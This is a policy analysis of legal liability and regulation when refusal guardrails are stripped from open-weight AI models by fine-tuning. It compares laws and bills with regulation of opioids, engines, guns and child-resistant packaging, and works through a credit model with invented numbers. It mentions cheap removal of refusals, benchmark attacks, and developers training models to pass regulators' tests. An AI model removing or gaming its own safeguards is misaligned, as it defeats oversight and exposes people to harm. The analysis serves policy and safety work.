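California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, had a compute test with almost the opposite effect. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million to train. Someone who fine-tuned one of these models would have taken on a developer's duties only by using at least 3 × 10^25 calculations, at a cost of more than $10 million. A model fine-tuned with less was a "covered model derivative", and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor the derivatives posed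 an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage, or something comparably serious.

For a model just over the size limit, 3 × 10^25 calculations is about 30% of the original training, so California and the Commission arrived at nearly the same threshold. The $1,200 removal would have fallen short by a factor of about 35,000 in computing power and about 8,000 in cost. But in the EU, a modifier who falls below the threshold has no provider duties, whereas SB 1047 explicitly kept the stripped copy the original developer's responsibility.

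The bill required developers to be able to shut down their models, but only the copies they controlled. They also had to explain how their testing dealt with modifications made after training, which would have been difficult for a company that had tested only the version it released. Refusal training could have counted towards reasonable care, but probably not for much if the developer knew that anyone could remove it for the price of a laptop.

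Many supporters of open models opposed SB 1047 because they thought no company could safely promise to control what strangers did with its weights. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 on different grounds, arguing that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. Measuring fine-tuning by the computing power it uses is open to a similar criticism, because regulators can tell very little from that amount about what the fine-tuning did.

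### Adding consequences to compute

In *The regulation of fine-tuning* (2025), law professor Philipp Hacker and operations management professor Matthias Holweg propose keeping the one-third computing-power threshold but also treating a modifier as a provider if a structured review finds that the modification created major risks. The review borrows from failure mode and effects analysis, a method engineers use to rank possible failures by how severe they are, how often they occur and how easy they are to notice.

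Hacker and Holweg's main reason is that a small amount of fine-tuning can greatly change a model's behaviour. They imagine an organisation that uses hate speech to fine-tune a model with systemic risk. If the AI Act placed duties only on original developers, nobody would have to assess the resulting bot, which would be much riskier. They also considered requiring thorough tests after every fine-tune, but decided this would be too heavy a burden for many of the businesses that customise models.

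Under their test, changing or bypassing the weights responsible for refusals would typically count as a substantial modification, however little computing power it took, so the pseudonymous uploader would become the provider of the stripped model. Their test fits the facts much better than the Commission's threshold does, because the uploader deliberately made the model more dangerous.

To decide who pays for the harm, Hacker and Holweg would run the same tests on the original model and the modified one:

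- If the original doesn't produce the harmful output to a statistically significant extent, only the modifier is liable.
- If the original produces it too, the original developer is liable.
- If both the original and the modification contributed, the two may be jointly liable, so the victim can claim the full amount from either.

Anyone can run this comparison on an open-weight model, because the original remains available to download. But it gives the developer a lot of credit for refusal training. If the original model refused nearly every dangerous request and the stripped copy answers them, the modifier takes all the blame. This would be true even if the refusals took ten minutes to remove, and even though the developer's own training had given the model the dangerous knowledge. A developer that released the same model with weak refusals would be much more exposed to liability, even though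 the stripped copies would be equally dangerous.

Hacker and Holweg still allow that the original developer can be liable in some cases, for example if it failed to guard against foreseeable alteration and misuse or gave inadequate warnings. For stripped models, that exception would matter more than the general rule, because developers know that people remove refusals.

The law firm is a harder case for their test. If the firm reviewed only its training data, it would find ordinary contracts and probably conclude that there was nothing to worry about. If it tested the finished model instead, it might discover that the model's refusals had weakened and that the firm had accidentally become a provider. Hacker and Holweg would lighten the burden by creating duties between those of a full provider and none at all. A company that made a substantial modification would have to evaluate the risks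 in proportion to the change, while one that made a minor modification would analyse the likely consequences and keep records. Small firms could use templates.

### The revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly makes software, including AI, a product. Each member state must pass laws to implement it, and it applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Models released earlier remain under the old rules, so the revised directive would not cover the Large 4 weights that Mistral published in October.

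A victim doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. The directive also lets courts presume a defect or a causal link in some technically complex cases. However, it covers only death and personal injury, damage to consumer property, and the loss of consumer data. The person injured with the stripped model's help could sue under it, but someone who lost money to a scam generally could not.

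#### The open-source exemption

Free and open-source software is exempt if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. As under the American rule on commercial distribution, university research models would probably be exempt, and free weights that promote a paid service would not. When a business builds an exempt model into a product it sells, the business can be liable for a defect in the model, but the model's developer can't.

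If a hobbyist stripped the guardrails from the model, the exemption may well protect them too, and the victim could then sue only the original developer or the attacker.

#### When a modifier becomes the manufacturer

Under Article 8(2) of the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available on the market counts as a manufacturer. A court first looks to the relevant product safety law to decide whether a modification is substantial. Hacker and Holweg argue that for AI models that law should be the AI Act, so that a new provider under the Act is also a new manufacturer under the directive.

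Using one definition for both laws would be simpler, but the choice of definition would matter more. If courts adopted the Commission's one-third threshold, a modifier who stripped the guardrails from a model would have no provider duties and would not become the model's manufacturer. Under the hybrid test, a modifier acting commercially would be both provider and manufacturer.

Where product safety law sets no threshold, the directive applies its own. The modification must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment didn't foresee, and it must also create a new hazard, change the existing one or increase the risk. Removing a capable model's guardrails increases the risk. But the original developer may have foreseen the removal, especially if it follows the EU's Code of Practice, which tells signatories to consider that possibility.

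As a result, a developer that carefully assessed the risk of removal would have more trouble arguing that someone else had become the manufacturer than a developer that never considered the risk. A sensible court would be reluctant to reward the second developer, and could treat its failure to consider such a well-known risk as evidence that its model was defective. But the wording still gives developers a reason to be vague about removal in their risk assessments.

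#### The original developer's remaining liability

A developer can still be liable after someone else modifies its model if the model was already defective at release. The developer can defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose later. But if the court finds that the model was defective at release, a third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce what the developer owes the victim.

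Most claims over stripped models would therefore depend on whether a dangerous model with easily removable refusals is defective from the start. The directive defines a defect by the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking into account the product's reasonably foreseeable use. It doesn't settle the dispute between a developer who says its model was safe until someone removed its refusals and a victim who says everyone in the field expected that to happen.

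Victims can also sue under national negligence law, which covers more kinds of harm. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to use the duties in the AI Act as a guide to reasonable care. They also cite a 2013 German ruling that Google had to act on defamatory suggestions in its search box once it knew about them. The ruling is a good precedent for hosted chatbots, but a developer that learns about a copy of its model with the guardrails removed can't correct that copy.

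### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* puts much more responsibility on the original developer. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published this model bill in July 2026 for state legislatures to adopt. It has no legal force.

The bill would treat advanced AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers. A developer could escape that status if someone else had substantially altered the model and the alteration was the proximate cause of the harm. The developer would have to prove both points, and the alteration would have to be one the developer couldn't reasonably have foreseen when it released or last updated the model. Routine fine-tuning wouldn't count, nor would any modification that the developer "knew or should have known the release would enable".

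The original developer would almost certainly fail to meet this standard after the $1,200 removal, because developers already know that people remove refusals. That knowledge would defeat the defence under this bill, although it makes no difference under New York's rule in *Robinson*. The exception might still help a developer whose closed model was stolen and then altered, because the developer had not enabled the change by releasing the model.

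Even as the manufacturer, the developer would be liable only if the victim showed that the model was defective. A court would consider, among other things, whether refusals and other guardrails were "reasonably robust" against "removal of safety training through fine-tuning". If the developer had released the weights or might do so, the court would also consider whether it had tested what happens when someone removes the safeguards. The developer would therefore get little credit for refusal training alone when a stripped copy causes harm, but could get a lot for a durable safeguard or a reassuring test of the stripped model.

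The bill would also cover other companies that help supply the model. A platform that hosted the stripped copy in the course of business would count as a distributor and could be jointly liable if its conduct was a proximate cause of the harm. That would give platforms a stronger reason to take down stripped models than their own terms of service do.

A supporter could say that the bill puts the cost on the company that knows the most about the model and chose to publish it. The victim is also much more likely to find that company than a pseudonymous uploader. There are several serious objections, though:

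- No safeguard may be good enough. Every model in TamperBench failed under the worst attacks, and the bill allows a court to find a defect even if the developer followed the state of the art. If courts demanded guardrails that fine-tuning can't remove, releasing the weights of a capable model could become a defect in itself. The word "reasonably" gives them room to avoid this, but developers would have to wait for rulings to find out how much.
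- It covers a lot of models. Besides a test based on training compute, Tsalidis defines a frontier model partly by whether it could cause death or serious injury if it ran without meaningful human control. The bill has no exemption for free or non-commercial releases, so a university could face the same claims as a large company.
- It would apply to harm that happens after the law takes effect, even if the developer released the model years earlier. An open-weight developer could do nothing about the copies already in circulation.
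- Developers would have to keep records for six years, including logs of how their models behaved, and a court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them. No open-weight developer has logs from other people's computers. A court should take that into account, but the bill doesn't tell it to.

The objection about old releases is the easiest to fix, because a legislature could limit the law to models released after it takes effect. Durability is harder, but a legislature could define "reasonably robust" by a set of attacks with a stated budget, or let developers rely on tests showing that a stripped copy would add little danger. Either change would make it clearer what developers should do before release, which the current wording describes only in general terms.

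### Other American bills

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim that lets people harmed by AI systems sue developers for defective design or inadequate warnings. A deployer, meaning a business or person that puts the system to use, could be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Someone who stripped a model's guardrails and put it to use would therefore be an obvious defendant. The original developer's liability is less clear and would depend largely on whether a court considered the removal a foreseeable danger that the design should have addressed.

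Illinois's SB 3444, a 2026 bill that OpenAI supported, would instead shield developers of the most expensive models from liability for certain catastrophic harms if they had published safety and transparency reports and hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer could qualify for this safe harbour without showing that its guardrails survive fine-tuning. The victim's best argument would be recklessness, for example if the developer's own tests had shown that a copy without guardrails could help build a weapon and it published the weights anyway. Recklessness would be harder to prove against a developer that never ran the test.

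### Regulating developers, modifiers or both

A law that makes only modifiers responsible will often leave victims with nobody to sue, while one that makes only original developers responsible lets people strip guardrails and share the resulting models without consequences. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares both options with a third, in which governments pass no new rules and rely on tort law and voluntary guidance.

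Williams and colleagues recommend that regulators start with the original developers, which are fewer and better funded than modifiers. Regulators should require these companies to consider how people might modify their models, work out which modifications would make the risk unacceptable, and add safeguards where feasible. The recommendation works best for closed models, whose developers can supervise fine-tuning on their own servers. Williams and colleagues accept that many of their suggested measures are impractical for open models.

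Williams and colleagues would add duties for modifiers only if modified models kept causing harm despite voluntary guidance and rules for original developers. Even then, most modifiers would be exempt. The rules would apply to someone who modified an already regulated model and either knowingly weakened its safeguards significantly or had other reasons to think the change had created an unacceptable risk. Heavy use of computing power could be one such reason, but it wouldn't be necessary. They point out that thresholds based on cost, data or computing power would all miss a small fine-tune that removes safeguards.

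This treats the two modifiers in the running example sensibly. It would cover the person who spent $1,200 to remove refusals, because they did so on purpose, but not the law firm that weakened its model by accident, unless the firm had another reason to suspect a serious risk. Covered modifiers would have to register with the authorities and show either that the change hadn't made the risk unacceptable or that they had taken steps to control it, such as keeping the model in a restricted environment. A security company that removes a model's guardrails to study software flaws could comply fairly easily.

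Williams and colleagues also suggest exempting modifiers when the original developer has shown that its model can't pose an unacceptable risk even without its safeguards. This would be useful because one good test before release could spare thousands of people from registering. It would also save regulators from pursuing hobbyists who remove safeguards from small models too weak to do serious harm.

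Rules for modifiers would be hard to enforce. A regulator in one country would struggle to identify the many people who publish stripped models, let alone make them register. Criminals would ignore the requirement, but it would have more effect on legitimate businesses that want stripped models for their own services. Hosting platforms could also require proof of registration before accepting an upload. Stripped copies that had already spread would remain available, however, so these rules can't replace a careful decision by the original developer about whether to publish the weights.

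## How regulators treat removable safeguards on other products

Regulators of painkillers, engines, guns and medicine bottles have dealt with removable safeguards for decades. They mostly act when a company wants to sell the product, whereas lawsuits over industrial machine guards start after someone gets hurt. None of these regulators requires a safeguard that nobody can defeat. Some judge the product as if a user had already altered it, so they give the manufacturer no credit for a safeguard that comes off easily. Others give credit for safeguards that slow people down.

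### Opioid tablets that resist crushing

An extended-release opioid tablet holds enough drug to relieve pain for many hours. People who want a high sometimes crush or dissolve it to snort or inject the whole dose at once. Manufacturers have responded with tablets that are hard to crush, turn to gel in liquid, or release a second substance to block the high.

A company can sell an opioid without any of these features. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wants some such products to remain available, partly because hospice patients may need medicine they can crush. What a company can earn with a good safeguard is permission to describe it on the label. In guidance for manufacturers, FDA's *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids* (2015), the agency recommends four kinds of evidence:

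- Laboratory tests, in which staff try simple and sophisticated ways of defeating the tablet and record how much effort each takes.
- Studies of how quickly the drug enters the body after someone has tampered with the tablet.
- Clinical studies, in which volunteers take the altered drug and rate how much they like it.
- Studies of whether abuse, overdoses and deaths fell after the product went on sale.

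The wording of the claim depends on the evidence. Data from before launch can support a claim that the tablet is "expected to deter" a particular kind of abuse, such as injection. To claim that the tablet has reduced abuse, the company also needs data from after launch. In both cases the label must state that abuse is still possible. A developer that described refusal training this way would have to write that it is expected to deter people who use the model as shipped but does not deter anyone willing to fine-tune it.

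The FDA sets no minimum effect that an opioid tablet must achieve to be labeled abuse-deterrent. It compares each tablet with others on the market and may refuse any abuse-deterrence claim for one that is easier to manipulate than an approved competitor, so the standard should rise as the technology improves. The agency also expects people to learn how to get around these tablets' protections, and it can require a new label when they do.

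Purdue Pharma's OxyContin shows how much this credit can be worth. In April 2013 the FDA (2013) approved a label for the harder-to-crush version stating that its properties should make injection difficult and reduce snorting. The agency also determined that Purdue had withdrawn the original version for safety reasons, so it would not approve generic copies of that version. Blocking cheaper competitors was probably worth more to Purdue than the label. *Purdue's development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition*, a study of company documents, describes how Purdue returned to the idea of a deterrent tablet when the regulatory climate changed and its officials worried about a more cautious FDA.

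The benefit to the public is less clear. In 2020 an FDA advisory panel voted 20 to 7 that reformulated OxyContin had meaningfully reduced snorting and injection, according to Fierce Pharma's *Purdue Pharma's reformulated OxyContin may not curb opioid abuse, FDA panel says*. But people could still misuse the tablet by swallowing it, and the Associated Press' *Experts* (2020) reports that the panel saw no clear evidence of fewer overdoses or deaths. *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, a study of overdose deaths in West Virginia, notes that measures such as the new tablet may have pushed some users towards heroin and fentanyl.

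A safeguard can therefore pass its laboratory tests and work as labeled without reducing the harm that people care about most. The same could be true of a model that keeps refusing harmful requests after heavy fine-tuning, if attackers use another model.

### How Opana ER made injection more common

Endo Pharmaceuticals sought the same two advantages for its opioid Opana ER that Purdue had received, and the FDA refused both. In 2012, Endo replaced the original tablet with one meant to resist snorting and injection. The FDA had approved the new tablet as a painkiller but refused a label claim that it deterred abuse, because the data did not show that the design would meaningfully reduce abuse. Endo also asked the agency to find that the company had withdrawn the original for safety reasons, which would have taken generic versions off the market. FDA's *Oxymorphone (marketed as Opana ER) Information*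 records that the agency refused this request too.

After the change, abuse of Opana ER shifted from snorting to injection, which is more dangerous because people share needles. *Community Outbreak of HIV Infection Linked to Injection Drug Use of Oxymorphone* (Conrad, Bradley and colleagues, 2015) describes an outbreak in a rural Indiana county that had usually reported fewer than five HIV cases a year. By 21 April 2015, the state had diagnosed 135 people, most of them linked to sharing syringes to inject Opana's active ingredient. Investigators in Tennessee had already tied injection of the new tablet to a serious blood disorder. *Thrombotic Thrombocytopenic Purpura (TTP)–Like Illness Associated with Intravenous Opana ER Abuse* reports an odds ratio of 35 for this association, with a plausible range of about 4 to 312.

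In March 2017, outside advisers to the FDA voted 18 to 8 that the benefits of Endo's opioid tablet no longer outweighed its risks. That June, the FDA (2017) asked Endo to stop selling it, the first time the agency had acted to remove an opioid from the market because of the consequences of abuse. Endo agreed in July. *Endo Pharmaceuticals, Inc.; Withdrawal of Approval of a New Drug Application* (FDA, 2020) formally withdrew approval, which made it illegal to distribute the tablet across state lines.

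The FDA was right to refuse Endo's request for credit, but the refusal didn't prevent the harm, because the tablet could be sold without the claim. The agency had to withdraw permission to sell, which it could do only because it had been collecting evidence about how people used the product. In its 2015 guidance, the agency tells companies to consider whether blocking one kind of abuse will push people towards a riskier one. Similarly, a person whose request is refused by an AI model may look for a stripped copy, which will then answer everything else they ask. Nobody appears to have measured how often that happens.

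### Engine settings within a mechanic's reach

An engine that is clean when it leaves the factory can pollute far more after someone changes its settings, often to get more power. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore requires many engines to meet emission standards at every setting in the "practically adjustable range", including settings the manufacturer never intended anyone to use.

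The current rule is in section 1068.50 of the federal regulations, which the government publishes online in the eCFR. It becomes mandatory with model year 2027. For physical adjustments, such as turning a screw, a setting is within reach if someone can change it inside these limits:

| Engine power | Who makes the change | Tools | Time | Cost of parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 kW | A typical user | Ordinary tools | 15 minutes | $30 |
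| 30 to 560 kW | A qualified mechanic | Ordinary tools, including those sold online | 60 minutes | $60 |
| Above 560 kW | A qualified mechanic | Any available tools | 60 minutes | No limit given |

The costs are in 2020 dollars and exclude labour and tools. Some drastic steps don't count, such as removing the cylinder head or making a special tool to get past a seal. For mid-sized engines, though, buying that tool does count once someone sells it. An adequate seal can therefore become inadequate without any change by the manufacturer. Refusal training went through a similar change in late 2025, when a free tool let users remove it with a single command.

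The test for software is stricter and has no time or cost limit. A setting counts as within reach if an experienced mechanic can change it with any available tool, including devices that alter computer code. The manufacturer can keep settings from counting by locking the software with a password or encryption, as long as it keeps the keys from spreading. If it sells software that outside mechanics could use to change the settings, every setting they could change with it counts as within reach.

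Refusal training would fail this test because nothing stops users from modifying published weights. Even the 15 minutes allowed for the smallest engines would have been enough to strip it from Llama 3.3. A regulator that followed the EPA's approach would measure the stripped model's dangerous capabilities and ignore how often the original refuses.

One exception could help developers. The EPA disregards a setting if changing it can't raise emissions without making the engine run so badly that the operator would notice. A self-destructing safeguard such as SEAM aims for a similar effect, and would earn credit under this approach if it worked reliably on large models.

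The agency can also buy engines and inspect them. If it learns that mechanics are in fact getting access to a setting, it can reconsider the manufacturer's claims for later model years. If the manufacturer failed to identify a setting, the agency can order it to treat that setting as a defect. If the manufacturer deliberately misled the agency, the agency can act against the engine's certificate.

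Even when manufacturers design for tampering, the person who tampers is still liable. The regulations ban anyone from knowingly disabling emission controls and ban the sale of parts that defeat them. The maximum penalties for disabling the controls, in 2016 figures, are $44,539 per engine for manufacturers and dealers and $4,454 for everyone else. These bans are hard to enforce. In 2020 the EPA estimated that people had removed the emission controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickup trucks over about a decade. Stopping people from stripping safeguards from AI models would be harder, because trucks are easier to find than modified copies of a model.

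### Guns that convert to automatic fire

US federal law restricts machine guns, which keep firing while the shooter holds the trigger, much more tightly than ordinary pistols. The National Firearms Act counts a weapon as a machine gun if it fires automatically, if its maker designed it to, or if someone can "readily" restore its automatic fire. A maker therefore gets no credit for disabling automatic fire if the change is too easy to reverse.

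The Act doesn't define "readily" in minutes or dollars, so courts consider the time, skill, equipment and parts that the work would take. They have been fairly strict. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in 2006 that a rifle qualified because the work would take only two hours with ordinary tools. In 1973 the Eighth Circuit reached the same result for a gun that needed about eight hours in a properly equipped machine shop. A safeguard that someone can remove in ten minutes would get no credit under either standard.

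That test fits poorly when a pistol never fired automatically, because there is nothing to restore. For such pistols, federal law mainly treats the small conversion part as a machine gun itself, so owning the part is generally a crime but selling the pistol is legal. Regulators have occasionally restricted the pistols themselves. In 1982 the federal firearms bureau ruled that certain semi-automatic pistols were so easy to convert that they already counted as machine guns, but it applied the ruling only to guns made from that June on.

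California now bars licensed dealers from selling some pistols because they are easy to convert into machine guns. Governor Newsom signed the ban, AB 1127, in 2025, and it took effect on 1 July 2026. It covers "machinegun-convertible pistols", which GunBroker's *California GLOCK Ban* describes as semi-automatic pistols with a particular kind of trigger bar that someone can "readily" convert by adding a converter. Fox LA's *California bans Glock-style handguns from commercial sale* reports that lawmakers mainly had Glock-style pistols in mind.

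The ban includes an easier approval route for some pistols already on California's list of approved handguns, according to the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025). A manufacturer that changes only the features that made a pistol convertible can submit the new version for testing without adding two other safety features that the state would normally require. California is crediting a safeguard against alteration by accepting an older standard on other points.

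The arguments for and against AB 1127 resemble those in the debate over open weights. In *AB 1127 Stops the Spread of DIY Machine Guns in California*, Greg Lickenbrock, an analyst at the gun-control group Everytown, argues that a novice shouldn't be able to convert a pistol into a machine gun within minutes using a 3D printer and a screwdriver, and that manufacturers must make their pistols harder to convert. The California Senate's *Veto Request* (2025), a state senator's letter to Governor Newsom, objects that conversion is already illegal and that the bill bans a widely used design for buyers who have committed no crime.

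The senator's objection has some merit. But a ban on conversion works only if the police can find the people who convert guns, whereas a change in design affects every new pistol. The law lets existing owners keep their pistols, so it will take a long time to affect the number in circulation. Five months of enforcement is too short to show whether the law has reduced crime.

### Medicine bottles that slow children down

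Regulators credit child-resistant packaging under a much looser standard. The Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970 requires packaging that is significantly difficult for children under five to open within a reasonable time, but explicitly does not require it to stop every child.

In the federal test for child-resistant packaging, testers give the package to pairs of children aged 42 to 51 months and let them try to open it for five minutes. They then show the children who failed how to open it, tell them they may use their teeth, and give them five more minutes. The package passes if at least 85% of the children fail to open it before the demonstration and at least 80% still haven't opened it by the end. A package can therefore be legal even if one child in five opens it within ten minutes.

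A second test checks that the safeguard doesn't obstruct legitimate users. At least 90% of a group of adults aged 50 to 70 must be able to open the package and, if it is reclosable, close it properly. People who still find it too hard can ask a pharmacist for an ordinary cap.

The requirement seems to have saved lives. Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the Consumer Product Safety Commission, estimated in 1996 that young children's deaths from prescription medicines were up to 45% lower than they would have been without it. But in an earlier study, the economist Kip Viscusi found no fall in aspirin poisonings attributable to the caps, and suggested that some parents had become careless because they trusted them. A company that builds on an open-weight model could make the same mistake if it assumes that the model's refusals will survive its own fine-tuning.

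Delaying a child is valuable because an adult may come back into the room. The test also assumes that the child is small, unskilled and unlikely to look up instructions. Refusal training would do well under similar assumptions. If a regulator cared only about people who type dangerous questions into an unmodified model, a 96.6% refusal rate like the one Mistral reported for Large 4 would easily pass.

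### What the regulators measure

The four approaches give refusal training very different amounts of credit, largely because they assume different opponents.

| Product | What the regulator judges | How it measures effort | What the manufacturer gains | How it can lose that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opioid tablets | The tablet before and after tampering, compared with rivals | Difficulty of tampering, drug released, how much volunteers like the result | A label claim, and sometimes protection from generics | New label, or removal from the market |
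| Engines | The engine at any setting within reach | Minutes, cost of parts and tools; for software, any available tool | Settings out of reach don't have to meet the standards | New findings, usually for later model years |
| Guns | The weapon that someone could readily make from it | Time, skill, equipment and parts, with no fixed limits | Permission to sell | New rulings or laws, usually for future sales |
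| Medicine packaging | The closed package as sold | Share of children who fail within ten minutes | Permission to sell | Failing the test |

The engine rule is the most useful model for measuring effort because a manufacturer can check its design against a stated time, cost and set of tools. The phrase "sufficiently robust" in the EU's Code of Practice leaves developers about as uncertain as "readily" leaves gunmakers. But fixed limits give manufacturers little reason to exceed them, for example by building a seal that lasts three hours when 61 minutes is enough. The FDA's comparison with rival products avoids that problem, but a company can't know in advance exactly what it has to achieve.

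The FDA also addresses developers' common worry that publishing safety tests will teach people how to defeat the safeguard. It asks companies to describe their laboratory tests on the label only in general terms, but to give the results of the clinical studies in detail. Regulators could ask for durability tests of AI models on the same basis.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Someone who learns to defeat a tablet's safeguard still has to repeat the work on the next tablet. Similarly, if altering an engine takes an hour, altering 10,000 engines takes 10,000 hours, so an EPA limit based on one mechanic's time is a useful guide to how many engines people will alter. A model's guardrails only have to be stripped once, and the next 9,999 users need only the time it takes to download the stripped copy.

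Guns come closest to the same problem, because people can share the design of a converter online as freely as a model stripped of its guardrails. But each owner still has to make or buy the part and fit it to a gun.

Regulators can also stop the supply of a physical product, because the manufacturer has to make each new item. When Endo stopped selling Opana ER, pharmacies ran out and people used up the tablets they had. Regulators have limited power over products already in use. California's law leaves existing pistols with their owners, and the EPA's new findings mostly affect engines that nobody has built yet. Published weights are different because people can keep copying them without the developer's help, and the copies don't wear out.

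Other industries deal with part of this problem by tracking buyers. Williams and colleagues point to EU rules that require food businesses to know whom they bought from and whom they supplied, so that a supplier can trace and recall a contaminated ingredient. Sellers of chemicals that could go into explosives must check that buyers have a legitimate purpose. Williams and colleagues suggest that companies modifying AI models could keep similar records. These records would help a developer warn business customers about a weakness, but anyone who downloads the weights can pass them on without keeping a record.

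Evidence about real use is also much harder to get for open-weight models. The FDA can look for changes in overdoses, deaths and the way people take a drug, yet it still took about five years after the launch of reformulated Opana ER to request its removal from the market. Nobody has comparable data for these models. A developer might therefore justify a claim that a safeguard is expected to deter misuse, but it would struggle to show that misuse had fallen.

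Models are easier to regulate than any of these products in one respect. Before release, a developer can strip the safeguards from its own copy, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and test almost exactly what an attacker would have. The EPA, by contrast, has to keep buying engines to find out what mechanics are doing to them.

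## Four rules for granting credit compared

A regulator could treat a removable guardrail in four ways. It could give full credit for the guardrail in the model as released, give no credit and judge the model with the guardrail removed, scale the credit to how well the guardrail survives tampering, or vary the credit with the type of harm and the people likely to cause it. Varying the credit fits the evidence best, but it depends on estimates that nobody can yet make with much confidence. For catastrophic misuse, giving no credit leads to almost the same answer and is far easier to apply.

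### What each rule measures

Under full credit, the regulator tests the model as released and counts every refusal in the developer's favour. OpenAI has argued for something similar, according to Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024). The company said that models such as GPT-3.5 were not high-risk if their providers excluded high-risk uses in their guidelines, regularly assessed the risk of misuse, and took reasonable steps to reduce it.

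Under a no-credit rule, the regulator assumes that someone has removed the guardrails, much as the EPA assumes that a mechanic will change any engine setting within reach. To get permission to release the model, the developer must show that the stripped version is safe enough. OpenAI applied this standard to itself before publishing gpt-oss.

Scaled credit depends on a durability test. A safeguard that withstands 10,000 steps of fine-tuning gets more credit than one that fine-tuning on ten examples can undo. The regulator has to specify the attacker's budget, skill and data for the test.

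Under the last rule, regulators identify who might cause each kind of harm and estimate how much the guardrail hinders them. Refusal training could then get a lot of credit for stopping a chatbot from giving dangerous advice to a distressed teenager, but very little for preventing biological attacks.

### An example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that refusal training prevents 90% of the harm that people would otherwise cause with the model as shipped and 40% of the harm from customised versions. It prevents only 5% of the harm from people who want a stripped copy, because a few of them give up. The credit is the sum, over these three kinds of user, of:

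share of expected harm × fraction the guardrail prevents

Expected harm means the harm each group would cause if the model had no guardrails. Harm counts as prevented only if it never happens, so refusing an attacker who then succeeds with another model doesn't count.

For everyday harm, suppose that as-shipped users account for 60% of the total, and customisers and stripped-model users for 20% each:

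(0.60 × 0.90) + (0.20 × 0.40) + (0.20 × 0.05) = 0.63

For catastrophic misuse, suppose the shares are 0%, 5% and 95%:

(0 × 0.90) + (0.05 × 0.40) + (0.95 × 0.05) = 0.0675

The same guardrail therefore prevents 63% of everyday harm and 6.75% of catastrophic harm. The four rules would credit it as follows, if the scaled rule counted only what survives deliberate removal:

| Rule | Everyday harm | Catastrophic misuse |
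|---|---|---|
| Full credit as shipped | 90% | 90% |
| No credit | 0% | 0% |
| Scaled to durability | 5% | 5% |
| By type of harm and user | 63% | 6.75% |

Full credit overstates protection against catastrophe by about 83 percentage points, while no credit understates it by less than 7. For everyday harm, no credit is worse than full credit because it ignores a guardrail that is mostly effective.

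These percentages don't account for the size of the harm. Suppose that, without guardrails, the model would cause an expected $100 million of everyday harm and $1 billion of catastrophic harm. Refusal training would prevent $63 million of the everyday harm and $67.5 million of the catastrophic harm. Preventing that much harm is a good reason to require the training, even for catastrophic misuse. But $932.5 million of expected catastrophic harm would remain, and a regulator deciding whether to allow the release should care mostly about that figure.

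The shares are the weakest part of the calculation because nobody has measured them. If stripped-model users caused half of everyday harm and as-shipped users 30%, the credit would fall from 63% to 37.5%. If the shares for catastrophic misuse were 10%, 10% and 80%, the credit would rise to 17%. Even with poor data, a regulator can therefore be fairly confident that refusal training deserves little credit against catastrophe, but the right credit for everyday harm is much less certain.

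In this example, durability matters much more for catastrophic misuse than for everyday harm. If a better safeguard prevented 50% of the harm from people using stripped models and nothing else changed, the credit would rise from 6.75% to 49.5% for catastrophic misuse, but only from 63% to 72% for everyday harm.

### When someone uploads a stripped copy

If a stripped copy is freely available, people who want one no longer have to remove the guardrail themselves, so it stops discouraging them and the 5% falls to zero. Some people who had been using the model as shipped will also switch. Suppose a third of the everyday harm from as-shipped users moves to the stripped copy. The shares then become 40%, 20% and 40%.

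| Situation | Everyday harm | Catastrophic misuse |
|---|---|---|
| No stripped copy available | 63% | 6.75% |
| Stripped copy available, nobody switches | 62% | 2% |
| Stripped copy available, a third of as-shipped harm moves to it | 44% | 2% |

Guardrails earned most of their credit for reducing catastrophic misuse because removing them took effort, so that credit disappears once one person has removed them and shared the result. The credit for reducing everyday harm falls because people switch to the stripped model. It would fall less for harms that users don't intend, since a distressed teenager, unlike a scammer, would have no reason to switch.

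People have published thousands of models with their guardrails removed. If a new model is likely to be popular, someone will probably publish a stripped copy soon after release, so a regulator should calculate the credit as if that copy were already available.

### What each rule encourages developers to do

Full credit encourages developers to raise the refusal rate as cheaply as possible. A developer that filters dangerous biology out of its training data gets no extra credit, because the benefit appears only after someone tampers with the model. Full credit also rewards excessive refusal. A model that refuses security researchers along with criminals may score better on a test of malicious requests than one built to tell them apart.

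A no-credit rule gives developers a strong reason to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights, since the regulator judges what the model can do with its guardrails removed. But it gives them no regulatory reason to spend money on training models to refuse harmful requests. Some would do so anyway to please customers, though refusal rates would probably vary as much as they do in Mistral's comparison of open models.

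A regulator can fix this by requiring guardrails separately. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University and supports reviewing open models before release, argues for this. He tells people who consider safety controls on open models pointless that users can remove them from closed models too, and that removability is "simply not a good reason for failing to put them in place". His argument for requiring guardrails is persuasive, but the review would still have to test a copy with the guardrails removed.

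Scaled credit is the only one of the four rules that directly rewards developers for making safeguards last. But developers may train their models specifically to pass the regulator's test. In TamperBench, for example, the Booster defence worked well against a weak attack but failed against a full-strength one. A regulator could keep some of its attacks secret, change them regularly and base credit on the worst result instead of the average.

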